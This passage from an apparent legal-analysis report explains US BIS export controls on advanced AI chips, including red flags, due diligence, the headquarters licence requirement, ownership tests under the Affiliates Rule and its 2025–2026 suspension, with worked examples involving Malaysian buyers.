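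BIS can reply that it tells sellers to question such customers, not to refuse them, and that a real business should be able to answer. A start-up with the money for a large server order has usually arranged somewhere to put the servers, and it knows its shareholders because it issued the shares to them. If an investor wants privacy, the start-up can name the investor to the seller in confidence. Flag 3 also does not apply if the founders work from home but give the address of a data centre, or if the order is small enough for personal use.

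The reply is convincing for flag 5, since the start-up can supply the missing information. It is less convincing for flags 1 and 2, because a company can't change when it was founded and the two flags fit so many buyers that a seller learns little from them. Arnold & Porter points out that companies will also have to monitor their transaction flows to spot a significant increase. Being checked can also put the start-up at a disadvantage, since a seller with more orders than chips may prefer an established customer whose file is already complete.

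### What BIS suggests sellers do and collect

BIS also lists seven due diligence actions aimed at new customers and IaaS providers, "especially" those outside Country Group A:1. That group consists mostly of members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a forum in which governments coordinate export controls. It includes Spain and the Netherlands but not Malaysia or Singapore. The actions are as follows.

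1. Check the customer's date of incorporation, for example for a company formed after October 2022.
2. Examine the customer's ownership for any party with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's, in a D:5 country or Macau.
3. Consider whether the end user and end use make sense, for example whether the customer's line of business fits the order.
4. Before doing business, tell the customer that the goods are subject to the EAR and would need a licence for countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, apart from those also in A:5 or A:6.
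5. Before doing business, seek an end-user certification that identifies every party and the intended use. The customer should also certify that it will not pass on the chips for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.
6. Ask the data centre to confirm in writing that the end user may operate there and that it has the infrastructure for the servers. BIS considers it best practice to check this with a site visit or an independent auditor.
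7. Find out whether the data centre can run more than 10 megawatts of such servers, and look harder at any that can.

The fourth and fifth actions apply to domestic customers as well as foreign ones. If the California maker sells servers to a company in Nevada, it has not exported anything, but that company could be a shell that will export them.

An eight-chip server draws roughly 10 kilowatts, so 10 megawatts can power about 1,000 servers, or 8,000 chips, excluding cooling. BIS applies the 10-megawatt threshold to the data centre's capacity, not the size of the order. An order of 20 servers for a huge site therefore calls for the additional scrutiny, but a buyer who spreads 1,000 servers over many small sites avoids it.

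BIS suggests that the seller's forms ask for the customer's name, address, contact details, website, line of business and role in the sale, with a copy of the business licence if the customer is new. The forms should also record the goods' destination and ECCN, the end user and the location of the relevant headquarters. The customer should state how it will use the goods and promise to comply with the EAR and pass the same requirements on to its own customers. A named person should sign and date the form for the customer. An IaaS provider should also attest that it is not giving access to the chips for training AI models on behalf of parties headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau.

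The seller should check the answers for errors and mismatches, such as a telephone number from the wrong country. BIS presents these suggestions as an addition to any certifications the seller already uses, and lets the seller decide which to adopt.

One choice on this list, a customer that will keep the goods as stock, fits awkwardly with flag 5. BIS asks how likely such a customer is to sell the goods abroad or in its own country. A distributor buying for stock has no installation address to give because it has no customer yet, which raises flag 5, and the final user is uncertain, which raises Red Flag 21. BIS clearly expects some legitimate buyers to be in this position, but it doesn't explain how they can clear the flags. A cautious maker could reserve the servers and ship them only when the distributor names a user, though this defeats much of the purpose of holding stock.

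### The legal weight of the two texts

BIS added Red Flag 21 to the Code of Federal Regulations through a rule in the Federal Register. It invited comments on the rule until 31 January 2025 and would need another rule to remove the red flag. The May 2025 guidance is a five-page document on BIS's website, and BIS can revise it much more easily.

Red Flag 21 is also worded differently from the May 2025 guidance. Under Red Flag 21, a seller "needs" to resolve the uncertainty before it proceeds. In the May 2025 guidance, BIS writes that the red flags "can assist companies", that companies "should" do the due diligence, and that the list of information consists of "suggestions". But ignoring Red Flag 21, the rest of the "Know Your Customer" guidance or the May 2025 guidance is not in itself a violation.

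Law firms describe the guidance differently. Arnold & Porter calls the due diligence "voluntary", though under the threat of more enforcement. Crowell & Moring writes that BIS expects companies to take the seven actions whether or not they see red flags, and that BIS could treat a failure to update company policies as an aggravating factor in a later case. These readings can both be right. Nobody can fine the maker merely for failing to ask a data centre for a letter, but if the servers are later found in Shenzhen, the missing letter will make it harder for the maker to argue that it took reasonable care.

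Crowell & Moring's reading conflicts with a paragraph in the older guidance that lets a seller that sees no red flags take the customer's word. A document on a website can't repeal that paragraph, and a seller facing charges could cite it. But few chip sellers that skipped the questions could claim to have had no red flags.

### Whether the guidance survived the November 2026 rule

The end of the AI Diffusion Rule doesn't affect the May 2025 guidance, which supports older controls such as the headquarters requirement. The guidance appears to still stand, since neither BIS nor Morrison Foerster lists its withdrawal in their summaries of what the November 2026 rule changes.

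In mid-2026, days after BIS confirmed the headquarters requirement, the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) gave similar advice. It told exporters and resellers to investigate the corporate structure and headquarters of their customers and end users, and warned them not to treat the end of the Diffusion Rule as a blanket safe harbour.

The November 2026 rule probably left Red Flag 21 in place too. The rule amends part 732, which contains the red flags, but BIS doesn't mention Red Flag 21 in its summary. The amendment more likely affects Red Flag 28, which concerns AI model weights classified under ECCN 4E091, because Morrison Foerster reports that the rule abolishes that classification.

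Some of the May 2025 text is now out of date. The notice in the fourth due diligence action covers only countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, so a seller that copies it word for word won't tell a Malaysian customer that shipments to Malaysia now need a licence too. Flag 9 has the same omission.

BIS has also widened the inquiry into ownership by requiring exporters, under the new control on data centres, to look for "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in a D:5 country or Macau. Flag 5 concerns only the headquarters of the customer and its ultimate parent. A company based in Kuala Lumpur with a 20 per cent shareholder in Shenzhen would not trigger flag 5, but the seller now has to find that shareholder.

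### A reseller in Malaysia

Suppose that in December 2026 a Malaysian reseller founded in 2025 orders 64 eight-chip servers from the California maker. The order contains 512 chips and costs $19.2 million, at $300,000 per server. On the order form, the reseller lists the site as "to be advised" and names a holding company in the British Virgin Islands as its parent. The maker has no evidence of a connection with China.

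The order raises several red flags before anyone asks a question. The final user is uncertain (Red Flag 21) and the installation address is unknown (flag 5). The ownership and headquarters information is incomplete (also flag 5), because the reseller has named a holding company as its parent, but the maker can't tell whether another company owns that parent or where the group has its headquarters. The reseller also can't have received any chips before October 2022 (flag 1). It is a new customer outside Country Group A:1, so BIS would expect all the relevant due diligence actions.

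BIS has published no model answers, but a seller can work out roughly what would satisfy it from the information it suggests collecting.

| Missing fact | Answers that would not resolve the flag | Answers that would |
|---|---|---|
| Installation address | The reseller's warehouse at Port Klang, or "a data centre in Johor" | A full address, with the data centre's confirmation that the end user may operate there and that it has room and power for 64 servers |
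| End user | "A confidential customer", or the name of another reseller | The name, address, headquarters and parent of the company that will run the servers, in a business that explains the order |
| Ultimate parent | A certificate of incorporation for the holding company, or the reseller's own letter denying any Chinese ownership | Shareholder records for each company up to the top, with independent evidence of where the top company has its headquarters |

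The letter denying Chinese ownership is inadequate because, with these red flags, the maker can't simply take the reseller's word. The certificate of incorporation is also inadequate because it shows only that the holding company exists.

When the maker asks for better answers, the reseller names a data centre in Johor, which confirms that it has a contract with the end user and about 650 kilowatts of spare capacity. The end user is a Malaysian software company with a long public record and a Malaysian parent. The reseller also sends the holding company's shareholder register, which lists a second offshore company as the sole owner. That company's owners "prefer to remain private".

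The maker now knows where the servers will go and who will use them, but not who ultimately owns the reseller. It should not ship, because a parent headquartered in Shenzhen would bring the reseller under the headquarters requirement, whatever the software company is like.

Since 19 November the maker has needed a licence for this order anyway, because the servers are going to Malaysia and neither the reseller nor the software company is known to have a US headquarters or parent. The maker could apply to BIS, but it would have to disclose what it has been unable to learn, since the EAR forbid applicants to conceal material facts. With other customers waiting, it gives the reseller a week to identify the owners and cancels the order when it hears nothing.

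If the second offshore company had belonged to a listed group headquartered in Kuala Lumpur, the maker could have shipped without a licence in October 2026, provided that nothing else in the EAR required one. In December it would still have had to apply for a licence, though with a complete file. If the records had shown a head office in Shenzhen instead, it would have needed a licence in either month.

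The new rule also gives a dishonest buyer in Malaysia a reason to pose as American, since that would let it escape the requirement for Malaysia. Before November 2026, it needed only to appear not to be Chinese. Morrison Foerster explains that a seller relying on the exclusion for US companies has to report the transaction. The seller also needs positive evidence of an American headquarters or parent, beyond finding no link to China.

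## The licence requirement that follows a company's headquarters

The Malaysian reseller lost its order because it would not reveal its owners. Before November 2023, the maker would have had much less reason to ask. The first chip controls depended mainly on where the chips were going, so a Shenzhen company could open a subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur and have servers delivered there without the seller needing a licence, unless some other control applied, such as the buyer being on the Entity List.

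### The November 2023 rule

BIS added paragraph (a)(3)(i) to section 744.23 of the EAR on 17 November 2023 because it was worried about companies from China and other embargoed countries "setting up cloud or data servers in other countries" and continuing to train AI models there. The paragraph required a licence to send advanced computing items to a company if it or its ultimate parent was headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, even where sales to other buyers needed none. BIS made no exception for allied countries, so the paragraph applied to a Shenzhen company's subsidiary in Madrid as well as one in Kuala Lumpur.

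The requirement was an end-user control that applied only if the seller had "knowledge", at the time of shipment, that the items were going to such a company. A seller that made proper inquiries but was deceived by a good forgery therefore did not violate this requirement.

BIS made a matching change for chips from foreign factories, many of which never enter the United States. Its "foreign direct product" rules bring some foreign-made goods under the EAR because their makers used American technology, software or equipment. Since November 2023, the rule for advanced chips has applied worldwide if the chips are for a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a D:5 country or Macau. BIS explained in a note to the rule that this company could be any party to the transaction, including the purchaser or an intermediate consignee. A seller of servers built in Taiwan therefore has to ask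 about the reseller's parent as well as the end user's.

In April 2024, BIS also added a reference to these companies to section 740.2(a)(9)(ii), which restricts the use of licence exceptions for advanced chips.

### How the requirement moved

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required a licence to send the most powerful chips anywhere in the world. BIS moved those chips, the ".a" items, from section 744.23 to the worldwide requirement in section 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A). The less powerful ".b" items stayed in section 744.23, as its February 2025 text shows (Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*). The move would have made little difference if BIS had enforced the new rule, because a seller that needs a licence for every foreign buyer also needs one for Chinese-owned buyers.

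BIS announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, which was due to take effect two days later. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reports that BIS would tell its enforcement officials not to enforce the rule in the meantime and would issue a replacement "in the future". The announcement did not change the text of the regulations. They still contained the worldwide requirement, which BIS had said it would not enforce, and no longer had a separate paragraph for the older requirement for Chinese-owned buyers of .a chips.

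Companies asked whether the older requirement still applied. More than a year later, in guidance dated 31 May 2026, BIS said that it did. The requirement predated the Diffusion Rule, so the promise not to enforce that rule covered only sales to companies without a headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. BIS located the requirement in section 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A) of the EAR.

In the FAQ of 17 June, BIS confirmed that the guidance also covered goods containing .a chips, including AI servers. Without that answer, a seller might have argued that the guidance applied only to loose chips, not to the servers in which data centres usually buy them.

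In the November 2026 rule, BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule and described the headquarters requirement as applying "at present". The .a requirement is still in section 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A), where the May guidance places it, and the .b requirement is in section 744.23(a)(3)(i). BIS used subparagraph (1) of the section 742.6 provision for the new requirement covering Malaysia and the other four countries, so a seller should check the amended text before citing a subparagraph.

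### Whether the seller has to know

The move also affects honest sellers, because section 742.6 has no knowledge condition. The law firm Hogan Lovells' alert *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* explains that BIS can therefore enforce the requirement for .a chips on a strict liability basis, even against a seller that did not know its customer's parent was in China. The alert extends this warning to .b chips, which is hard to reconcile with section 744.23, since that section begins by limiting its prohibitions to sellers with knowledge.

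BIS defends the requirement for .a chips by saying it predates the Diffusion Rule, but the earlier version required knowledge. If BIS promised not to enforce what the Diffusion Rule added, a seller could argue that strict liability was one of the additions. The law firm Baker McKenzie gives this argument some support, writing that the May 2025 announcement "effectively meant a return to the end-user control license requirement". Hogan Lovells reads the 2026 guidance the other way, and BIS's citation of section 742.6 favours that reading.

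Few sellers will be able to use the argument. A seller that never learned where its customer was headquartered has ignored a red flag, and BIS may still be able to show knowledge. The argument would help a seller that had obtained convincing but false shareholder records.

### A Malaysian subsidiary at each date

Suppose a Malaysian company, wholly owned by a group headquartered in Shenzhen, orders 100 of the California maker's servers for its own data centre in Johor. The servers contain .a chips. Neither company is on the Entity List, and nothing suggests a military use.

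| Date of shipment | Main provision | Does the maker need a licence? |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | None based on headquarters | No |
| December 2023 | § 744.23(a)(3)(i) | Yes, if it has knowledge of the parent in Shenzhen |
| February 2025 | § 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A) | Yes, according to BIS, which regards the 2023 requirement as continuous |
| December 2025 | The same, with BIS not enforcing the Diffusion Rule | Disputed at the time; BIS later answered yes |
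| Early June 2026 | The same, confirmed by the May guidance | Yes |
| July 2026 | The same, with the FAQ | Yes, and BIS has now confirmed that the guidance covers goods containing .a chips |
| December 2026 | § 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A), as amended | Yes, because of the parent and also because the servers are going to Malaysia |

If the same group had put the servers in Madrid, the answers would be the same, but in December 2026 the parent would be the only reason the maker needed a licence. If a Malaysian family owned the Johor company, the maker could have shipped without a licence in December 2023 and, relying on BIS's promise, in December 2025, but it would need one by December 2026.

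### The dispute over a year of sales

Two days before BIS published its guidance, an anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" began to circulate in Washington. According to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), the memo alleged that the government's decisions had left Chinese companies with unrestricted access to the most advanced AI chips. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, called the situation "a HUGE problem" and cited a Tencent subsidiary in Malaysia as an example.

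Nobody has published a reliable count of the chips involved. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China* repeats an estimate of hundreds of thousands from one unnamed South China Morning Post source. The article refers to chips in its opening but to servers in the sentence reporting the estimate, so it isn't clear which the source was counting.

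Two hundred thousand chips would fit in 25,000 eight-chip servers, worth $7.5 billion at $300,000 each. Two hundred thousand servers would cost $60 billion and draw about 2 gigawatts before cooling, which would be difficult to conceal. Chips are the more believable unit, but one anonymous source is weak evidence for either figure.

Tom's Hardware also suggests that purchases by subsidiaries could help explain a 366 per cent increase in shipments of AI chips to Malaysia. That is possible, but a national total doesn't show who owned the buyers, and non-Chinese companies could lawfully buy chips for Malaysian data centres during that period.

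According to Bloomberg reporting that Tech Times summarises, officials spent the week after the guidance arguing over whether their own policy had left a gap, and whether companies had used it to ship Nvidia's Blackwell chips to Chinese-linked firms in Malaysia and Singapore. In public, BIS maintained that the requirement had applied since November 2023. The Tech Times account needs some caution because it puts the gap at nearly 18 months, although only about twelve and a half months separated the announcement from the guidance, and it attributes to BIS a sentence that two lawyers at Holland & Knight wrote.

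The text of the regulations favours BIS's argument that the sales needed licences. A promise not to enforce a rule doesn't repeal it, and the rule still in the regulations was, if anything, stricter than the 2023 one. On the day of the announcement, BIS also published guidance that lists an unknown headquarters as a warning sign (flag 5). That warning would make little sense if companies known to be headquartered in Shenzhen could buy without a licence.

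Sellers can reasonably reply that BIS failed to give them fair notice. BIS had moved the requirement for .a chips from the older section into a rule, then announced that it would not enforce the rule. Flag 5 still had a purpose without those chips, because the requirement for .b chips had stayed in that section. If officials did disagree about what their policy allowed, it would be hard to blame a company's lawyer for being unsure. This might not make the sales lawful, but it would make them harder to punish, especially as crimes, because a criminal case requires wilfulness.

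According to the law firm Pillsbury, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked in November 2025 for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, to decide whether the announcement was a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act. On 12 May 2026 the GAO decided that it was. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) write in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* that this meant the policy could not formally take effect until BIS had submitted it to both houses of Congress and the head of the GAO.

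A seller to a Chinese-owned company therefore cannot rely much on the announcement as legal permission. But the decision's reasoning goes further than BIS needs, because it also applies to sellers of .a chips to ordinary Malaysian or Spanish companies. They had relied on the same announcement, and nobody in the government was suggesting that they had done wrong. Rosenbaum and Levitt expected the decision to have little practical effect because the GAO cannot make BIS enforce anything.

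### What data centres could keep doing

The guidance also had to cover chips that were already running. If the Johor company's servers had left California without a required licence, General Prohibition Ten could forbid anyone who knew this from using, storing or servicing them. Applying the rule strictly might have shut down working data centres, including some whose operators had only housed another company's machines.

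BIS wrote that the guidance did not require "bona fide operators of data centers" who were otherwise following the EAR to stop using, storing, disposing of or servicing the items. This allowance lasts "until further notice". Hogan Lovells and Baker McKenzie read it as relief from General Prohibition Ten, though BIS doesn't name the prohibition.

BIS did not define a bona fide operator. The company that houses the servers could qualify. The Shenzhen group's own subsidiary perhaps could too, if it had bought the servers openly and honestly believed that no licence was necessary. In that case, the company that the 2023 rule was meant to stop would be allowed to keep using the chips. BIS may have accepted this to avoid disruption, or may not have thought it through.

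The allowance does not cover new purchases, and it gives the maker in California no relief. In its guidance, BIS referred readers to the procedure for voluntary self-disclosure, under which a company reports its own possible violations. Crowell & Moring advises companies reviewing past sales to consider using it. Disclosure could reduce any penalty for the maker, but it would also give BIS evidence of a sale that BIS might never have investigated.

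The allowance suggests that BIS thought it possible that chips had reached Chinese-owned companies without licences. It is not necessarily an admission that they had, because it would also have been a sensible precaution if BIS had no idea how many data centres were affected.

### What "headquartered" means

The requirement depends on where a company or its ultimate parent is headquartered, but BIS does not define "headquartered" or "ultimate parent" in section 744.23, the May guidance or the June FAQ. A seller has to start with the ordinary meaning of "headquarters", which is the place from which a company's senior managers run it.

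The founders of an AI company in Shenzhen might set up a Singapore holding company and transfer the business to it. If the chief executive, the finance director and most other senior staff still work in Shenzhen, a Singapore certificate of incorporation should not satisfy the seller. BIS wrote "headquartered", not "incorporated", and a test that a company could pass by filing papers would do little to stop the overseas data centres that worried BIS.

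If the managers have moved to Singapore and run the company from there, the ordinary meaning of "headquarters" suggests that the company's are in Singapore. This holds even if the founders are still Chinese citizens, because the requirement depends on where companies are located, not on people's nationality. Keeping a large engineering subsidiary in Shenzhen wouldn't bring the Singapore parent under the headquarters requirement either, because the requirement takes account of a company's parents but not its subsidiaries. Chips that the parent sends to the Shenzhen subsidiary would still need a licence.

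A company between these two is harder to classify, such as one with board meetings in Singapore, engineers in Shenzhen and a chief executive who travels constantly. A seller could ask where the senior managers live, where they sign large contracts and which office the company lists as its head office in filings and on its Chinese website. If the answers conflict, the seller hasn't determined where the headquarters is, and flag 5 applies.

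Since November 2026, a delivery to Singapore has needed a licence whichever answer about the headquarters is right, because the company has no American parent. The location of the headquarters still determines whether the company can receive chips in Madrid without a licence, and it may also affect BIS's decision on a licence for Singapore.

### What "ultimate parent" means

A single chain of wholly owned companies has one company at the top. Other ownership structures may have no obvious top, or several.

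A Malaysian telecoms group and a Shenzhen cloud company might each own half of a joint venture in Kuala Lumpur. If a company can have only one ultimate parent, it is hard to say which owner qualifies, and perhaps neither does. If it can have more than one, the Shenzhen company counts, and the joint venture's servers need a licence for that reason.

Baker McKenzie reports that when the requirement first took effect, companies were asking whether an entity could have more than one ultimate parent, and that the 2026 guidance does not settle the question. The firm notes that BIS refers at one point to entities that "have ultimate parent companies" in the embargoed countries, which "arguably prolongs the debate". The plural is weak evidence, because BIS was writing about several entities and would naturally refer to several parents even if each entity had only one.

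Suppose instead that the Malaysian group owns 51 per cent. It now looks like the parent, but the shareholders' agreement may let the Shenzhen company appoint the chief executive and most of the board. BIS doesn't specify whether shares or control decide the matter. In the same section, BIS uses the phrase "majority-owned" in its policy for reviewing licence applications, so it could have written a majority test into the licence requirement and did not. A careful seller would take that as a reason to look at control as well as share percentages. (The 50 per cent test in the suspended Affiliates Rule concerns companies owned by listed parties and does not define "ultimate parent" here.)

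The ultimate parent and its headquarters are harder still to identify when the owner is a fund. A fund registered in the Cayman Islands might own the Johor company, with a management firm in Hong Kong choosing the fund's investments and a pension scheme in Canada providing most of the money. The seller might regard the fund, the manager or the largest investor as the ultimate parent. If it chooses the fund, it then has to decide where a fund with no staff has its headquarters. The most natural answer may be the manager's office in Hong Kong, which is in China for export-control purposes. The Canadian scheme, though, may own most of the fund without having any say in what the Johor company does.

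The wording also leaves a gap for companies owned directly by individuals, because BIS refers to an "ultimate parent company". If a woman living in Shenzhen owns all the shares of a company that a professional manager runs from Kuala Lumpur, the company has a Chinese owner but no Chinese parent company. The seller would have to ask whether she really runs the business from Shenzhen, in which case its headquarters may be there. Crowell & Moring advises sellers to analyse "ultimate beneficial ownership", meaning the people who ultimately own or benefit from a company. That analysis would identify her, but her ownership alone doesn't determine whether the headquarters requirement applies.

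These examples matter to a seller that has all the documents and still can't apply the rule. The seller can ask BIS for an advisory opinion or apply for a licence, explaining the ownership structure and why it is uncertain. Most sellers with other customers waiting will probably find it easier to drop the order.

### What happens to the application

BIS reviews many licence applications under a presumption, which indicates how it will decide unless it has a good reason not to. In the 2023 rule, BIS adopted a presumption of approval for most buyers in the D:1 and D:4 countries outside D:5, but a presumption of denial for any buyer there with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. If a buyer's ultimate parent is unknown, the seller may not know whether it needs a licence, and if it applies for one, BIS may not know which presumption to use.

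The presumption of denial never applied in every case. Under the early 2025 text of section 744.23, BIS allowed case-by-case review for controlled chips unless they met the .a performance parameters and were designed or marketed for data centres. A Chinese-owned subsidiary could therefore apply for weaker chips without facing a presumption of denial.

In January 2026, BIS extended case-by-case review to some data-centre chips for China and Macau. It named Nvidia's H200 and its equivalents as the upper end of the range. *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026), an alert from the law firm Morgan Lewis, gives the limits as a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out.

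The seller must certify that its Chinese orders will not delay American ones or take factory capacity away from chips for American customers. It must also certify that the total it ships to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it has shipped to American customers for use in the United States. A maker that has shipped 100,000 of a chip at home can therefore send 50,000 to China, so China can receive up to a third of the combined total.

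The conditions on customers address the problem of unknown users more directly. The seller must confirm that no party to the deal is on a restricted list and that nobody will use the chips for military, intelligence or weapons purposes. The Chinese company receiving the chips must check its own customers and prevent unauthorised people from using the chips remotely. If that company rents out computing power, the seller must identify the intended remote users in certain countries of concern. The application must also describe the physical security at the site.

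An independent American laboratory must test the chips in the United States before each shipment. The laboratory cannot have ownership ties to China or financial ties to the seller or the end user. Chips made in Taiwan must therefore pass through the United States on their way to China. On 14 January 2026, the day before the rule took effect, the White House announced a 25 per cent tariff on imported chips in the same performance range. Many chips that stay in the country are exempt.

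The laboratory can establish what a chip is but not who will use it in Shenzhen. BIS relies largely on the seller and the Chinese customer to report who the user will be. Morgan Lewis warns that a customer's certification is not enough when other evidence suggests it is false, and recommends that sellers also look into the buyer's customers.

The new policy does not help the Malaysian subsidiary because, according to Morgan Lewis, it covers only direct exports from the United States to end users in China or Macau. BIS will consider an application on its merits if the parent orders H200s for a data centre in Shenzhen, but still applies a presumption of denial if the subsidiary orders the same chips for Johor.

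BIS wanted to stop Chinese companies from using subsidiaries to avoid the conditions, all of which it can attach to a direct sale. Even so, treating a chip in Johor as a greater danger than the same chip in Shenzhen is odd, because American officials would presumably find the chip in Shenzhen harder to inspect. The policy also gives subsidiaries a strong reason to conceal their Chinese parents, since an honest application will probably fail.

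## The Affiliates Rule and the duty to work out ownership shares

The headquarters requirement applies to any company based in China, whether or not the US government has a complaint against it. The Entity List, by contrast, generally covered only the companies that BIS had named on it until September 2025. Sellers could therefore supply a listed company's subsidiary abroad without the licence they would have needed to supply the company itself. BIS closed this gap with the Affiliates Rule, but the government suspended the rule six weeks later as part of a trade deal with China.

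### The old standard and the new one

BIS describes both standards in *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), which took effect on 29 September 2025 and appeared in the Federal Register the next day. Under the old "legally distinct" standard, a listing covered a company's branches but not its separately incorporated subsidiaries. A seller therefore needed a licence to supply a listed Shenzhen company's Beijing branch, even if the branch used another name. The listing did not apply to sales to the company's subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur unless BIS had also listed the subsidiary or the goods were really for the parent.

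The Affiliates Rule extended Entity List restrictions to any foreign company in which listed parties own a stake of 50 per cent or more. It did the same for the Military End-User (MEU) List, on which BIS names foreign military users, and for some parties on the Treasury Department's sanctions list. BIS took the threshold from the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which has long used it for sanctions. The rule doesn't cover American companies, so a listed group's subsidiary in Nevada falls outside it.

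### How to count to 50

Suppose two companies on the Entity List own 30 and 25 per cent of the Madrid company, and a Spanish family owns the other 45. BIS adds the listed stakes together to get 55 per cent, so the rule covers the Madrid company even though neither listed owner has half of it. A combined stake of exactly 50 per cent is also enough, as in BIS's example of two listed owners with 35 and 15 per cent.

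If the owners' listings differ, the strictest one applies to the whole company, however small the stake of the owner with that listing. In Baker McKenzie's example, an Entity List party holds 2 per cent of a company and an MEU List party holds 48 per cent. Together they hold 50 per cent, so the company faces the stricter Entity List restrictions.

BIS assesses an indirect holding by testing each company in the chain separately, starting at the top, rather than by multiplying the percentages. If a company meets the 50 per cent threshold, BIS treats it as if it were listed itself and counts its entire stake in the next company. If it falls short, its stake doesn't count. Davis Polk's *BIS adopts 50% rule* (2025) reports that OFAC compares this to a light switch.

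Suppose the two listed companies hold their 30 and 25 per cent in a Singapore holding company, which owns 60 per cent of the Madrid company. Their combined 55 per cent puts the holding company over the threshold, so BIS counts its full 60 per cent stake and the rule covers the Madrid company too. Multiplying 55 by 60 per cent would give 33 per cent and wrongly suggest that the Madrid company is not covered.

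| Structure | Share by multiplying | Share as BIS counts it | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed companies own 30% and 25% of the buyer | 55% | 55% | Yes |
| The same two own 55% of a holding company, which owns 60% of the buyer | 33% | 60% | Yes |
| A listed company owns 50% of a middle company, which owns 50% of the buyer | 25% | 50% | Yes |
| A listed company owns 49% of a middle company, which owns 60% of the buyer; the listed company owns the other 40% directly | About 69% | 40% | Probably not |

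The third structure comes from BIS's FAQ on the rule. The last comes from OFAC's practice, and Davis Polk notes that BIS's FAQs do not expressly repeat it. The firm expects BIS to follow OFAC because BIS wrote that it was adopting OFAC's rule. A seller should still be wary of relying on this, since the listed company has more than two-thirds of the economic interest in the buyer.

This method can produce odd results. If a listed company owns half of the first company in a chain of five, and each company owns half of the next, the listed company has an economic interest of only about 3 per cent in the last one, but the rule still covers that last company. In the Singapore example, if the second listed shareholder sells 6 percentage points of its 25 per cent stake to an unlisted buyer, the listed stakes fall to 49 per cent, and the rule no longer covers the holding company or the Madrid company.

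The rule depends only on ownership. According to Baker McKenzie's summary of the FAQs, a listed company that controls a buyer but owns less than half of it does not bring the buyer under the rule. The End-User Review Committee, made up of officials from several departments who decide on listings, would have to add that buyer to the list by name. The committee can also exempt an affiliate it considers low-risk.

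### Red Flag 29

A seller can do this arithmetic only if it knows the percentages. BIS's Red Flag 29 covers a seller that knows a listed party owns some of the buyer but doesn't know how much. The seller has "an affirmative duty to determine the percentage of ownership". If it can't, it must obtain whatever licence the owner's listing requires, unless a licence exception is available. An exception will rarely help a chip seller, since there are few of them and BIS's example involves a company that works on the International Space Station.

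Suppose the California maker reads in a trade magazine that a listed company has "invested in" the Madrid company. Under the ordinary duty to inquire, good evidence that the servers will stay in Madrid and that the investor has no say in how the company uses them might satisfy the maker. Red Flag 29 also requires the maker to find out what percentage of the Madrid company the investor owns. The rule doesn't require a licence if the share is 12 per cent, but if nobody will tell the maker the share, it has to treat the Madrid company as if the listed investor owned at least half of it.

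This gives an honest buyer a good reason to disclose its shareholders. A company that is 12 per cent owned by a listed investor loses the sale, or waits for a licence, unless it can prove that the stake is no larger.

The licence application has to name the listed owners and explain how the seller tried to find the percentage they own and why it couldn't. If BIS finds that the listed parties own less than half, it returns the application with a note that no licence is required. This gives the seller something close to the official clearance that BIS offered in its abandoned 2004 safe harbour, but only after a full application.

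BIS also wrote the duty in Red Flag 29 into section 744.11 of the EAR, so it is more than guidance. BIS can enforce the rule on a strict liability basis, but a seller's knowledge still affects the penalty. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Adopts 50% "Affiliates Rule"* warns that if a seller proceeds without a licence and the rule turns out to cover the buyer, BIS may treat that decision as evidence of knowledge.

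The outcome is less clear if the maker ships without finding the number and the stake later proves to be 12 per cent. The maker could argue that it never needed a licence. BIS could answer that section 744.11 required the maker to resolve the red flag or get a licence before shipping, and that the maker did neither.

Red Flag 29 does not apply to a buyer whose owners are entirely unknown, like the Malaysian reseller with private offshore shareholders, because the seller has no knowledge of a listed owner. That buyer raises flag 5 instead. But BIS wrote, in a table explaining the rule, that exporters have an "affirmative responsibility to know the ownership of the foreign companies" in their transactions. This statement is hard to reconcile with the older guidance on when a seller may rely on what the customer says. Davis Polk interprets the statement to mean that BIS expects sellers to collect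 ownership information in nearly every case.

### Stakes below half

A listed party's stake of less than 50 per cent doesn't trigger the rule, but BIS treats a "significant" minority stake, or other close ties such as shared board members, as a red flag. The seller should then check that the goods are not going to the listed party, and bear in mind that BIS may list the buyer later. The rule also doesn't cover the parent companies of listed parties, but BIS advises similar caution with them.

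BIS gives no figure for "significant". A listed shareholder with 49 per cent surely qualifies, but one with 1 per cent of a publicly traded company probably doesn't. BIS asked the public whether the threshold should be lower than 50 per cent, so it evidently saw some risk in smaller stakes.

### The suspension and the trade truce

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced the suspension in a television interview on 30 October 2025, just after President Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea. The White House confirmed it two days later. ArentFox Schiff, a law firm, remarked that the news had not come from BIS, the agency that wrote the rule. In exchange, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*, China agreed to suspend the export controls on rare earths that it had announced on 9 October. It also agreed to issue general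 licences for exports of rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American users.

The suspension began on 10 November 2025 and was due to last a year. *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026) reports that Bessent announced on 23 September 2026 that the two governments had extended the Busan truce to 10 January 2027. BIS later extended the suspension to the same date. BIS gave no reason in its notice, but the matching dates make it fairly obvious that the truce was the reason, and DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) also links the extension to the truce. BIS wrote in the notice that it had not considered the public comments on the rule and would leave them for later rulemaking.

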